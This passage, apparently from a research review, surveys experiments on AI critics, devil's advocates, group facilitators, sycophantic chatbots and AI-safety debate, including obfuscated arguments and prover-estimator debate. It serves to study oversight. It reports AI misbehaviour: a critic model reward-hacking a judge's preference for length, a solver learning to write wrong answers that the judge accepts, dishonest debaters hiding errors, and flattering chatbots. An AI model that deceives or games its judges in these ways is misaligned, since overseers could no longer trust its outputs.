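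In another scenario, a taxi driver chose the route that was less often late and either arrived on time or got stuck. Without AI, people were 32 points more likely to switch to the worse route if the driver got stuck. Direct advice cut this difference to 10 points, and the questioning chatbot left it at about 25. Direct advice also greatly reduced the influence of a random number on people's estimates of daily births in the US, while the chatbot's questions had no clear effect.

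Direct advice backfired in a scenario about magazine subscriptions. The researchers sometimes added a *decoy*, a print-only subscription at the same price as one for print and online together, which makes the combined one look like a bargain. The decoy reduced the share of people choosing the cheap online subscription by 10 points without AI, about 17 points with the questioning chatbot and 30 points with direct advice. The chatbot that gave direct advice could identify the decoy, explain how it works and then recommend the combined subscription, so a critic that correctly names a bias can evidently still give biased advice.

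Compared with no AI, the questioning chatbot made a clear difference only on a pair of moral dilemmas, where people's answers became more consistent. When people later faced similar scenarios without AI, neither kind of help had a lasting effect.

Uneven dropout makes these results less secure than the large sample suggests. About 94% of attentive participants in the group without AI finished, compared with 70% of those who got direct advice and 65% of those who got questions. Those who dropped out differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculated that some of the effects could shrink a lot or even reverse under the most pessimistic assumptions about the dropouts. Employees can't abandon a required review as easily, but they can rush through it.

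The chatbot asked people to examine their thinking but didn't argue against their choice or give them an objection to answer, so its reflection prompts weren't counter-cases in the strict sense. The trial therefore can't show that counter-cases fail, but it suggests that an organisation shouldn't replace them with a chatbot that asks thoughtful questions.

### An AI that always objects

An early experiment by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, came closer to testing a counter-case. It had 140 participants, who sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. They chose a category, saw the AI's help, and chose again. The AI played one of three roles:

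- The *recommender* named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The *analyser* showed the evidence for and against every category, much like evaluative AI, and marked two as likely.
- The *devil's advocate* highlighted only evidence against the person's choice and suggested an alternative, even when the AI agreed with the person.

People could get about 80% of these items right without help. Some worked with an AI that was right 90% of the time, and others with one that was right 65% of the time. The researchers told participants how accurate their AI was.

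With the better AI, people made the most accurate decisions when it only recommended an answer. With the worse AI, they were most accurate with the analyser, though its lead over the recommender wasn't statistically significant. The devil's advocate generally reduced overreliance and increased underreliance with both AIs, and people were reluctant to keep using it.

These results make sense given how often people were right. If they chose correctly about 80% of the time, about four in five of the devil's advocate's objections were to correct answers. This is close to the earlier example of a critic that must object to every analysis when 80% are sound. Nobody checked the objections before people saw them.

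This AI could only highlight words, whereas a current model can write a detailed argument and cite documents. The groups were also small, with just over 20 people for each combination of role and accuracy. So the experiment is weak evidence of how good a modern AI critic could be. But the extra underreliance arose because the AI objected to everything, and that would apply to a modern critic too.

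### When ordinary advice already pulls people back

People often argue for forced opposition because they think a chatbot will otherwise tell users what they want to hear and push them further in the direction they already favour. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the second claim on about 1,500 Americans across 30 kinds of decision, including investing money, estimating a tax bill, and choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

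Each person did ten of these tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The researchers measured how far apart people with opposite leanings ended up.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together than they did without a chat, by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with right answers, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the effect, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

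This is probably because even a flattering chatbot mentions things the person hadn't thought of. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the person's leaning. The more sycophantic chatbot raised fewer of these and brought people's views together less, but even it didn't drive them significantly further apart than no chat did.

This weakens the usual argument for forced opposition. If an ordinary chat already gives people some reasons against their first idea, a counter-case has to add more to be worth requiring. A fair test would compare a counter-case with an ordinary chat as well as with no AI. The experiment had no group that received a counter-case, so it can't show which would do better.

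The participants had little reason to defend their leanings, which they had formed minutes earlier about decisions worth a few dollars. Krafton's chief executive had far more at stake. He also asked how to proceed without a deal, while the participants opened by describing a choice and mentioning which way they leaned. A chatbot can more easily raise the other side when someone asks about a choice than when someone asks how to carry one out.

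Cheng et al. (2026) seem to contradict this result, but the two findings are compatible. In their experiments on personal conflicts, sycophantic AI left people more convinced that they were right. The comparison, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, was with an AI instructed to be critical but polite, so people may have become less convinced with the critical AI, more convinced with the sycophantic one, or both. The finding is encouraging for counter-cases because it suggests that a critical AI leaves people less sure of themselves than a flattering one, though it doesn't show whether they were right to be less sure.

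### Decisions without a right answer

Many important decisions have more than one defensible answer, so nobody can count how often people follow wrong advice in these cases. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such decisions at the AI company Anthropic in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, the specialists had two reasonable options. A coin flip determined which one the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

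The specialists went with the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

A counter-case could help here by making the best honest case for the other option. The specialists might still have followed whichever case they read first, or last, but they would have known they had a choice. The result also shows a weakness in requiring managers to reply in writing. A manager could answer every objection with arguments absorbed from the original analysis and believe they were his own.

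People might learn from experience which AI to trust, but usually only if they find out whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed science and logic questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

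Directors rarely get such quick feedback, so they are unlikely to notice by themselves that a critic raises too many false objections. An organisation can give them some feedback by having them practise on old cases with known outcomes.

### Effects side by side

The table compares each design with the alternative in the first column. "No clear change" means any difference could easily be due to chance, and a dash means the experiment has no suitable measure.

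| Comparison | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benk and Miller: recommendation or no AI | — (less evidence demanded) | — | No clear change | — |
| Kim and colleagues: explanation or bare answer | Higher | Lower | Higher if AI right, lower if wrong | No clear change |
| Kim and colleagues: sources or bare answer | Lower | Lower | Somewhat higher | Longer |
| Warren and colleagues: explanation or bare verdict, all with evidence | No clear change | No clear change | — | — |
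| Li and colleagues: selected comments or other ways of showing them | Lower | — | Higher | — |
| Bo and colleagues: disclaimer or ordinary advice, logic questions | Lower | No clear change | No clear change | Similar |
| Bo and colleagues: implicit or stated answer, bean estimates | Lower | Higher | No clear change | Much longer |
| BIT: direct advice or no AI | — | — | Less bias in three scenarios, more in one | Longer |
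| BIT: reflection prompts or no AI | — | — | No clear change in those four scenarios | Longer |
| Ma and colleagues: devil's advocate or recommender | Generally lower | Higher | Lower with the better AI | — |
| Conlon and Schwardmann: ordinary chat or no AI | — | — | Higher in tasks with right answers | About 3 minutes longer |

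## Experiments with groups that have an AI devil's advocate

Boards and committees make many of the decisions for which an organisation might require a counter-case. An objection can have more effect on a group than on a single reader, because it may support a member who already has doubts or remind someone of a fact that nobody else knows. But people who already agree with one another may find it easier to dismiss the objection.

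### Predicting reoffending with an unreliable adviser

Chiang and colleagues ran the most direct test of an AI devil's advocate in groups, although the AI model they used is now very old. They recruited 350 people for 120 groups, which started with three members each. Each group judged eight real defendants. Members read the defendant's age, race, charge and criminal record, and privately predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years. They then saw a prediction from an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat and voted again. The majority vote became the group's decision, and each member earned 40 cents if it was correct.

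The researchers deliberately made RiskComp unreliable by training it on data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier offences. In the experiment, it was correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. The practice cases included no defendants from the excluded group, so participants had no chance to discover the weakness. An organisation is in a similar position when it uses a trusted AI system on a new kind of problem.

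The critics, as described earlier, opposed either RiskComp or the group's majority, and were either one-off or interactive. Another 24 groups had no critic.

Only the interactive critic that opposed RiskComp significantly raised accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047), with each group scored against the average for the same case. When an answer is either right or wrong, a standard deviation is at most about 50 percentage points, so the gain was at most about 7 points, or roughly one more correct decision in every 15.

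Even this small gain is uncertain, because Chiang and colleagues made twelve comparisons, testing four critics against no critic on three measures. If the critics had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still be statistically significant nearly half the time.

No critic significantly reduced overreliance. The gain in accuracy came mainly from the kinds of defendant in RiskComp's training data, not from those for whom its predictions were least accurate. The researchers gave the critics no information about the training data, so the critics couldn't identify the predictions that deserved the most suspicion. One critic raised a relevant question, whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but nobody in the group could look up the answer. In a disconfirmation review, someone could give the critic a description of the AI system and its known weaknesses,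 and ask it to cite the relevant line.

The critics that opposed RiskComp didn't significantly increase underreliance either. Groups with the one-off version followed correct advice slightly more often, though this could be chance (p = 0.062). Perhaps its weaker objections made people more confident in advice they had been about to reject.

RiskComp was right in only about 56% of cases, so a critic that opposed it had good reason to object in the other 44%. An organisation's AI system should be right much more often, so the same critic would raise far more false objections.

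The critics that opposed the majority had no clear effect on accuracy or reliance. This is discouraging for disconfirmation reviews, in which the critic opposes whatever the organisation is about to do. However, the difference in accuracy between the two targets could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

In the chat logs, the interactive critics invited quiet members to speak, and one pointed out that a defendant was 21 and not a juvenile. Members wrote about 200 more words with the interactive critic that opposed RiskComp than without a critic. But critics also repeated themselves and asked about facts that weren't in the defendant's profile. Some replies took so long to generate that the conversation had moved on by the time they appeared.

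Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups with the one-off critic of RiskComp. They also found their teammates' information less useful than people without a critic did. Yet people generally rated interactive critics higher in quality than one-off ones. Constant argument seems to have lowered members' opinions of themselves and each other more than their opinion of the critic.

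### Choosing a professor from scattered information

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* reports a much larger effect. In this experiment, 138 groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship. The best candidate, A, had four exceptional ratings, while B and C had three each. Each member saw only some of the ratings, which favoured a different candidate for each member. Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for A. With an AI facilitator that posted to the whole group, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the same number did when each member had a private facilitator.

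The facilitator could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or act as devil's advocate for a rival candidate. Every ten seconds, its program checked for new messages. When it found one, GPT-5 scored each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how much it would help at that moment. If no score was above 70, the facilitator stayed silent. Otherwise, GPT-5 wrote the highest-scoring intervention. If someone posted another message in the meantime, the program discarded the draft and started again.

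The scoring instructions favoured devil's advocacy when all three members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. They discouraged it when members already disagreed, the discussion had just begun, or the facilitator had recently objected. These rules address some of the problems in Chiang and colleagues' chats, where critics repeated themselves and replied too late.

The experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the same groups also got summaries and nudges. Nearly everyone saw a summary. A devil's advocate message reached 76% of people with the shared facilitator and 56% of those with a private one, yet the two versions were equally successful. This is only weak evidence that the objections weren't essential, because the facilitator objected when it assessed that a group needed it, not at random.

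The summaries alone could explain much of the gain. They listed how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate, and participants knew that the candidate with the most was the right choice. The shared facilitator's prompts also included the topics each member had private information about, though not the ratings. A company rarely knows so precisely what information each of its staff has.

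A group was counted as failing if two members chose A and the third chose B. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose, and they exchanged nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement, so the facilitator may have raised the success rate partly by getting people to agree. More widely shared information can't explain why groups with private facilitators did better than unaided groups. At least two members had seen enough to identify A as the best candidate in only 13 of the privately assisted groups, compared with 18 of the unaided groups.

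The groups in this experiment didn't have a flawed AI analysis to review, either. They had to overcome scattered information rather than a confident document recommending B. The result is good evidence that an AI facilitator can help a group combine what it knows, but only indirect evidence about counter-cases.

An earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), tested an AI facilitator without a devil's advocate. In it, 281 groups of five chose a city for a sporting event. In some groups, GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds to draw out quiet members and keep track of pros and cons. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of unaided groups. But 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31% of unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

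The devil's advocate may not explain the better result in the hiring experiment, because the later facilitator also used a newer model and chose when to intervene, and its groups had an easier start. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, all five members of each group initially had information favouring the same wrong city, while one member of each hiring group had information favouring the right candidate. Groups of students who chose a pilot without AI help also did far better when one member was right from the start.

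The city experiment does show where a counter-case might be useful. If the groups with an AI facilitator had chosen by counting the pros and cons they mentioned, 63% would have picked the best city. Most of these groups had the facts they needed but stuck with their first favourite. A critic could have told them that their own evidence favoured another city, whereas with a neutral list of pros and cons they would have to notice this themselves.

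### One junior and three seniors

The people in these experiments were strangers of equal rank, but at work some members of a group may have power over another's pay. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in South Korea with 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, although everyone received the same amount in the end.

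Each group chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The seniors' instructions stressed stability and the junior's stressed bold results, so the junior usually favoured a different option. Each group did one task without AI, and in the other GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages.

Both seniors and juniors were more satisfied with the process and the decision when the AI took part. Juniors' *psychological safety*, meaning how free they felt to disagree, rose from 3.7 to 4.1 on a seven-point scale, but the increase could be due to chance. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion".

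Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added a version meant to protect the junior. The junior could send the AI a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own. The AI also kept posting its own counterarguments, so the seniors couldn't tell which objections came from a person.

Letting juniors relay their views through the AI backfired. Those who could do so averaged 3.2 for psychological safety, compared with about 4.3 among juniors working without AI, and they felt less influential. They typed somewhat more text, but the increase wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and they sent no more messages. Interviews suggest this was partly because seniors often ignored the AI (one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it"), so juniors watched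 the group dismiss their own opinions. Juniors also had to wait up to eight messages for the AI to post.

The 2026 paper covers 24 groups, but 12 of them appear to be the groups from the 2025 paper, because several averages match exactly and some interview remarks are in both papers. The finding that juniors like ordinary AI counterarguments therefore seems to rest on only 12 juniors.

About 80% of the decisions in the 2026 paper matched the seniors' preference. The tasks had no right answer, so the seniors may have been justified in holding firm. But an organisation could easily mistake the juniors' greater satisfaction for greater influence. Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a critic improves decisions, since Chiang and colleagues' most accurate groups felt worse about their work, and the juniors in the 2026 paper felt better about decisions that mostly still went against them.

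Lee and colleagues suggest requiring each member to reply briefly to the AI's objection before the group votes. They haven't tested this, but it is close to what a disconfirmation review requires, and it would make the AI harder to ignore.

### Designers facing repeated objections

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) tested a more combative critic on 45 design students, who worked alone. Each student drafted ideas for a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. One third then received two rounds of four objections from an AI agent, each from the point of view of someone the website would affect. Another third followed written instructions for thinking of such objections themselves. The rest only reviewed their own work. Everyone then revised their ideas.

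| Average number of ideas | Edited | Added |
|---|---|---|
| **AI objections** | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| **Written instructions** | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| **Own review** | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Students who reviewed their own work mostly added ideas and never deleted any. Those who faced the agent were more willing to change their existing ideas. One student had proposed a chatbot to answer residents' questions. After the agent objected that older people might not use smartphones or computers, the student changed the plan so that the chatbot would pass people on to the city's call centre.

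Students reported the same amount of reconsideration with the agent as with the written instructions, and the difference in edits could be due to chance. A good set of questions may therefore do much of what an AI critic does, at least for someone willing to work through them. The experiment shows that objections can change a plan, but not that they improve it, because nobody independent judged the revised proposals.

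Students could also tell the agent which ideas to leave alone. Eleven of the 15 did so, and some protected their plans to use a chatbot or AI. This option gives designers welcome control over their work, but it would be a mistake in a disconfirmation review. For example, Kim could have told a critic to accept that the studio's leaders had to be removed and to object only to the wording of the letters.

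### Whom to challenge, when, and in front of whom

| Experiment | What the AI challenged | When | Who saw it | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | AI advice or the majority's view | At the start, or in reply to members | Whole group | Yes |
| *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* | An emerging consensus | When agreement came too quickly | One member or the whole group | Yes |
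| Lee and colleagues | The majority's view | Every eight messages | Whole group | No |
| Han and Martelaro | One person's draft | After the first draft | That person | No |

Of these experiments, only the hiring one compared private and public messages. Accuracy was identical, but people with the shared facilitator revealed more private information about the best candidate than unaided groups did, an average of 2.3 items against 1.7. They also rated their facilitator higher than people with private facilitators did, some of whom disliked that each member got different messages. In a formal review, a public objection is also harder for a manager to quietly forget, because everyone knows it exists. But making objections public isn't enough on its own, since the seniors in South Korea ignored objections that the whole group could see.

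It seems sensible for the AI to object when a group is about to settle, as the two-stage system does, instead of after a fixed number of messages, but none of these experiments compared the two schedules directly. In all of them, people had already formed a view or received instructions that steered them towards one, so the experiments can't show whether an objection works better before or after a first judgement.

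### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would start with the document that a disconfirmation review is supposed to examine. Groups would receive AI-written analyses, such as plans for merging hospital laboratories, and decide whether to approve them. Some would be sound and others would contain a serious planted flaw that members could confirm from the attached records. The researchers would randomly assign each group to one of four arrangements:

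1. The analysis alone.
2. The analysis and a neutral AI summary.
3. The analysis and a counter-case of the same length as the summary.
4. The analysis and the same counter-case, which the group must answer in writing before it votes.

Comparing the second and third arrangements would separate the effect of an objection from the effect of more reading. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether requiring a reply matters. The researchers should count rejections of flawed and sound analyses separately, and report majority votes as well as unanimous ones. Once they knew whether a counter-case helped, they could vary its timing and audience. They could also present the same text as a colleague's work, since some of the South Korean participants thought they would have paid more attention to a person.

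Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose groups approve half of the flawed analyses without a counter-case and 35% with one. If each group judged one flawed analysis, the researchers would need about 170 groups in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or about 2,000 people in total with groups of three. Chiang and colleagues had at most 28 groups for any one critic, though each group made eight decisions. Alsobay and colleagues recruited 1,475 people, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

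## Experiments in which two AI systems argue before a judge

In a disconfirmation review, the critic attacks the analysis and the manager has to defend it. If the critic is a strong AI system, it may outmatch the manager, and a sound plan can lose because the manager defended it poorly. *Debate* removes this mismatch by having two equally able AI systems argue for opposing answers, with each able to attack the other's claims. A judge, either a person or another AI system, chooses between the answers.

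In the hospital case, one model would argue for merging the laboratories and another against it. The model in favour could have refuted the false objection about blood rules by quoting the regulations, instead of leaving a colleague to look them up. So a debate can expose false objections as well as flaws in a plan.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge hears no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. Kim was in that position when he read ChatGPT's strategy for Krafton.

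### Why lying should be harder than exposing a lie

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Its central claim is that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to make a false story fit all the surrounding facts, while the opponent needs to find only one fact that it doesn't fit.

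"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller sees only the line of argument that two able opponents chose to contest, rather than a full list of arguments about the two places, so at the end she has to judge only a small question about passports.

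The mathematical version starts with a judge who can make only quick checks. If a single advocate answers question *q* with argument *x*, the judge can confirm only answers for which there is some argument she can check herself:

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*),

where *H* is the judge's verdict. If an opponent can reply with any objection *y*, a good answer has to survive all of them:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*).

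Each extra round adds another step of this kind. Irving and colleagues proved that such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, given enough rounds and perfect play on both sides. PSPACE is the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below about a million. The judge can't count them, but Alice also has to give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they repeat this until, after about 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

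Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple AI model, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest program and a dishonest one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, it picked the honest program's answer 88.9% of the time. In this version, the dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start. It did much better when it could change its answer.

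The argument depends on several assumptions. The advocates must be about equally strong, or the stronger may tell lies that the weaker can't refute. They must be able to find any flaw, and they can't be allowed to fake the evidence they show. The judge must be able to settle the last small question and be willing to give up a mistaken belief. In the original proposal, the advocates could choose what to argue for and could even agree. Most later experiments assign the sides, as a required counter-case does.

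### Arguments too tangled to refute

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a serious problem they found by running debates between people, mostly about physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

A debater can start with an answer that may be false and add a smaller claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has only about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. He treats this claim as true, uses it to support his answer, and repeats the process many times. If the answer is false, some of the smaller claims are probably false too, but he doesn't know which. An honest opponent can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart.

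Checking a few steps of an analysis doesn't help much. If a merger's projected savings rested on 200 small estimates and one was badly wrong, a judge who checked ten at random would have a 5% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for tangled arguments, but they did have remedies for other tricks. For example, a debater might make a vague statement and later change its meaning. To deal with this, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy.

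One reply is to make the advocate write out every step in full, but this gives up the main advantage of debate, that the judge reads only a small part of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes another. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. Bob no longer has to find the hidden error. If Alice's argument is tangled, he can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't show which of those probabilities is unreasonable because she doesn't know where the error is either.

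The drawback is that Alice can also lose with a correct argument if its conclusion depends too heavily on exact probabilities. Suppose her conclusion needs 50 independent claims to be true. If each is 99% likely, the conclusion is 61% likely (0.99⁵⁰). If each is 98% likely, it is 36% likely. A one-point difference that nobody could defend decides the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*, meaning that small changes in these probabilities must not have large effects on the conclusion. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a false argument, even an unstable one, without needing much more computing power than the prover.

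This proof concerns idealised debaters, so it isn't evidence about how managers or current models behave. The first version contained an error, which three of the authors later fixed by changing the definition of stability. Still, the proof suggests that a critic preparing a counter-case who can't find the mistake in a forecast can legitimately object that it depends on too many uncertain estimates, and ask for a test that doesn't depend on all of them. For the hospitals, a month of trial deliveries would be better evidence than more spreadsheet analysis.

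### Advocates who learn the judge's weaknesses

Another worry, which Irving and colleagues raised themselves, is that advocates will learn what misleads the judge. If one advocate opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may never be able to change the judge's mind. An advocate who gains from winning also has a reason to exploit any bias that helps, even one unrelated to the truth.

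In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, and rewarded it for convincing a weaker model that acted as judge. In early runs, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this.

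With that limit, the critic made the judge more reliable. When the researchers trained the solver without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate. With a critic, the verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. An extra round of argument compensated for using an even weaker judge. A critic can therefore protect a weak judge from a persuasive advocate, but there must also be safeguards to keep the critic from misleading the judge. A drawback of the word limit is that some good objections take more than 150 words to explain.

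An organisation could create the same problem without training a model, by repeatedly rewriting its critic's prompt and keeping the version whose objections the director upholds most often. Testing the prompts on old analyses with known flaws is safer.

### The first experiments

In the first debate experiments with people, Parrish and colleagues had debaters argue over the answers to hard questions about long texts, with one or two turns each. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that this didn't significantly help the judges. The 2023 paper tested longer debates in which the judge could take part and the debaters could quote from the text. Judges did better with these debates than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Many of the judges' errors in consultancies arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent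 would have had a strong reason to point out.

Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters that could see a text hidden from the judge. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates between stronger models helped both human judges and weaker AI judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The last result makes sense if persuasive skill helps the honest side more, though one might expect better persuaders to mislead more people.

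The hidden text may explain much of this success, because it let the debaters give the judge facts she couldn't have got otherwise. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested AI judges on questions where the debaters had no such advantage. On these, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly. It could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, mentions an earlier suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability, which could explain part of this.

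The hospital director is more like the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, because she hasn't read the courier's log, but two models that have read it can quote it to her.

Decision-makers also tend to start with opinions. Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, and found that debate helped them more than consultancy did. Many people already have firm views on these topics. Carro and colleagues wanted to know what happens when beliefs are weaker and each person judges only one debate.

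### 507 human judges

Carro and colleagues chose ten areas of science and technology that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and 3D printing of organs. For each area, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false in each pair. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

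The judges first chose the statement they thought was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate group, they then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy group, they questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. Both groups then chose again. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments, which also tested group discussion and whether a debate on one question helped with a related one.

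| | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| **Consultancy** | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| **Majority vote after debate** | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| **Confidence-weighted vote after debate** | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but people only went from doing worse than a coin toss to doing slightly better. They finished just nine points ahead of the consultancy group, and with groups this small, that gap could be due to chance.

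The people who changed their answers provide better evidence. After a debate, 23 people switched, 19 from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If people had switched regardless of whether they were right, about 13 or 14 of the 23 would have moved to the right answer. After a consultancy, which has a single advocate, more people switched, but they did so about equally in both directions, with 16 moving to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

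Consultancy also raised people's average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 compared with 58 to 68. A manager who feels much surer after a long talk with one model may therefore have learned nothing about whether he is right.

Debate helped most among judges who began with a mistaken belief about the whole topic, such as that nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft. The share of these judges who chose the right statement rose from 20% to 44%, so more than half were still wrong after reading a good case for the truth.

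The groups in the voting results never met. Carro and colleagues formed them afterwards by combining the answers of people who had read the same debate. Giving more weight to confident judges produced the highest accuracy, but it was right in only two more of the 72 groups than an ordinary majority vote. Confident answers were still right more often. Among people who had read debates, 74% of answers given with confidence of at least 75 were right, compared with 61% of all answers.

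In another experiment, discussing a debate did not make people's answers more accurate. Participants read the debate, answered, and then discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes. They were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it. If several directors have to judge an argument, they should probably write down their answers and their confidence before anyone speaks.

These results concern questions with one true answer and statements that Carro and colleagues wrote without having experts verify them. The judges also promised not to look anything up, whereas a director can check the courier's log. Debate is probably more useful for settling the disputed facts behind a decision, such as whether night trips take longer than an hour, than for making the decision. A question like "Should we merge the laboratories?" has no hidden right answer for an advocate to defend.

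### AI systems as judges

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results.

| AI judge | Right before | Right after debate | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes, better |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, worse |

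Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from the debate and had plenty of chances to go wrong. The human judges knew much less and had more to learn. Carro and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, and it wouldn't apply to a company's internal records, which no model has seen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested weak AI judges with a critic that didn't have to defend false answers. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

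Some judges were told to start from a true or false belief about the topic. Among those with false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after the debate, but GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%, even though GPT-5.2 had gained the most from debate when it had no assigned belief. An AI judge that has first read the manager's enthusiastic summary might also become more likely to keep a mistaken view after a debate.

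Adding more AI judges didn't solve the problem. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Outnumbered copies often gave in to the majority, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from several models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. These panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain.

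### When the better advocate wins

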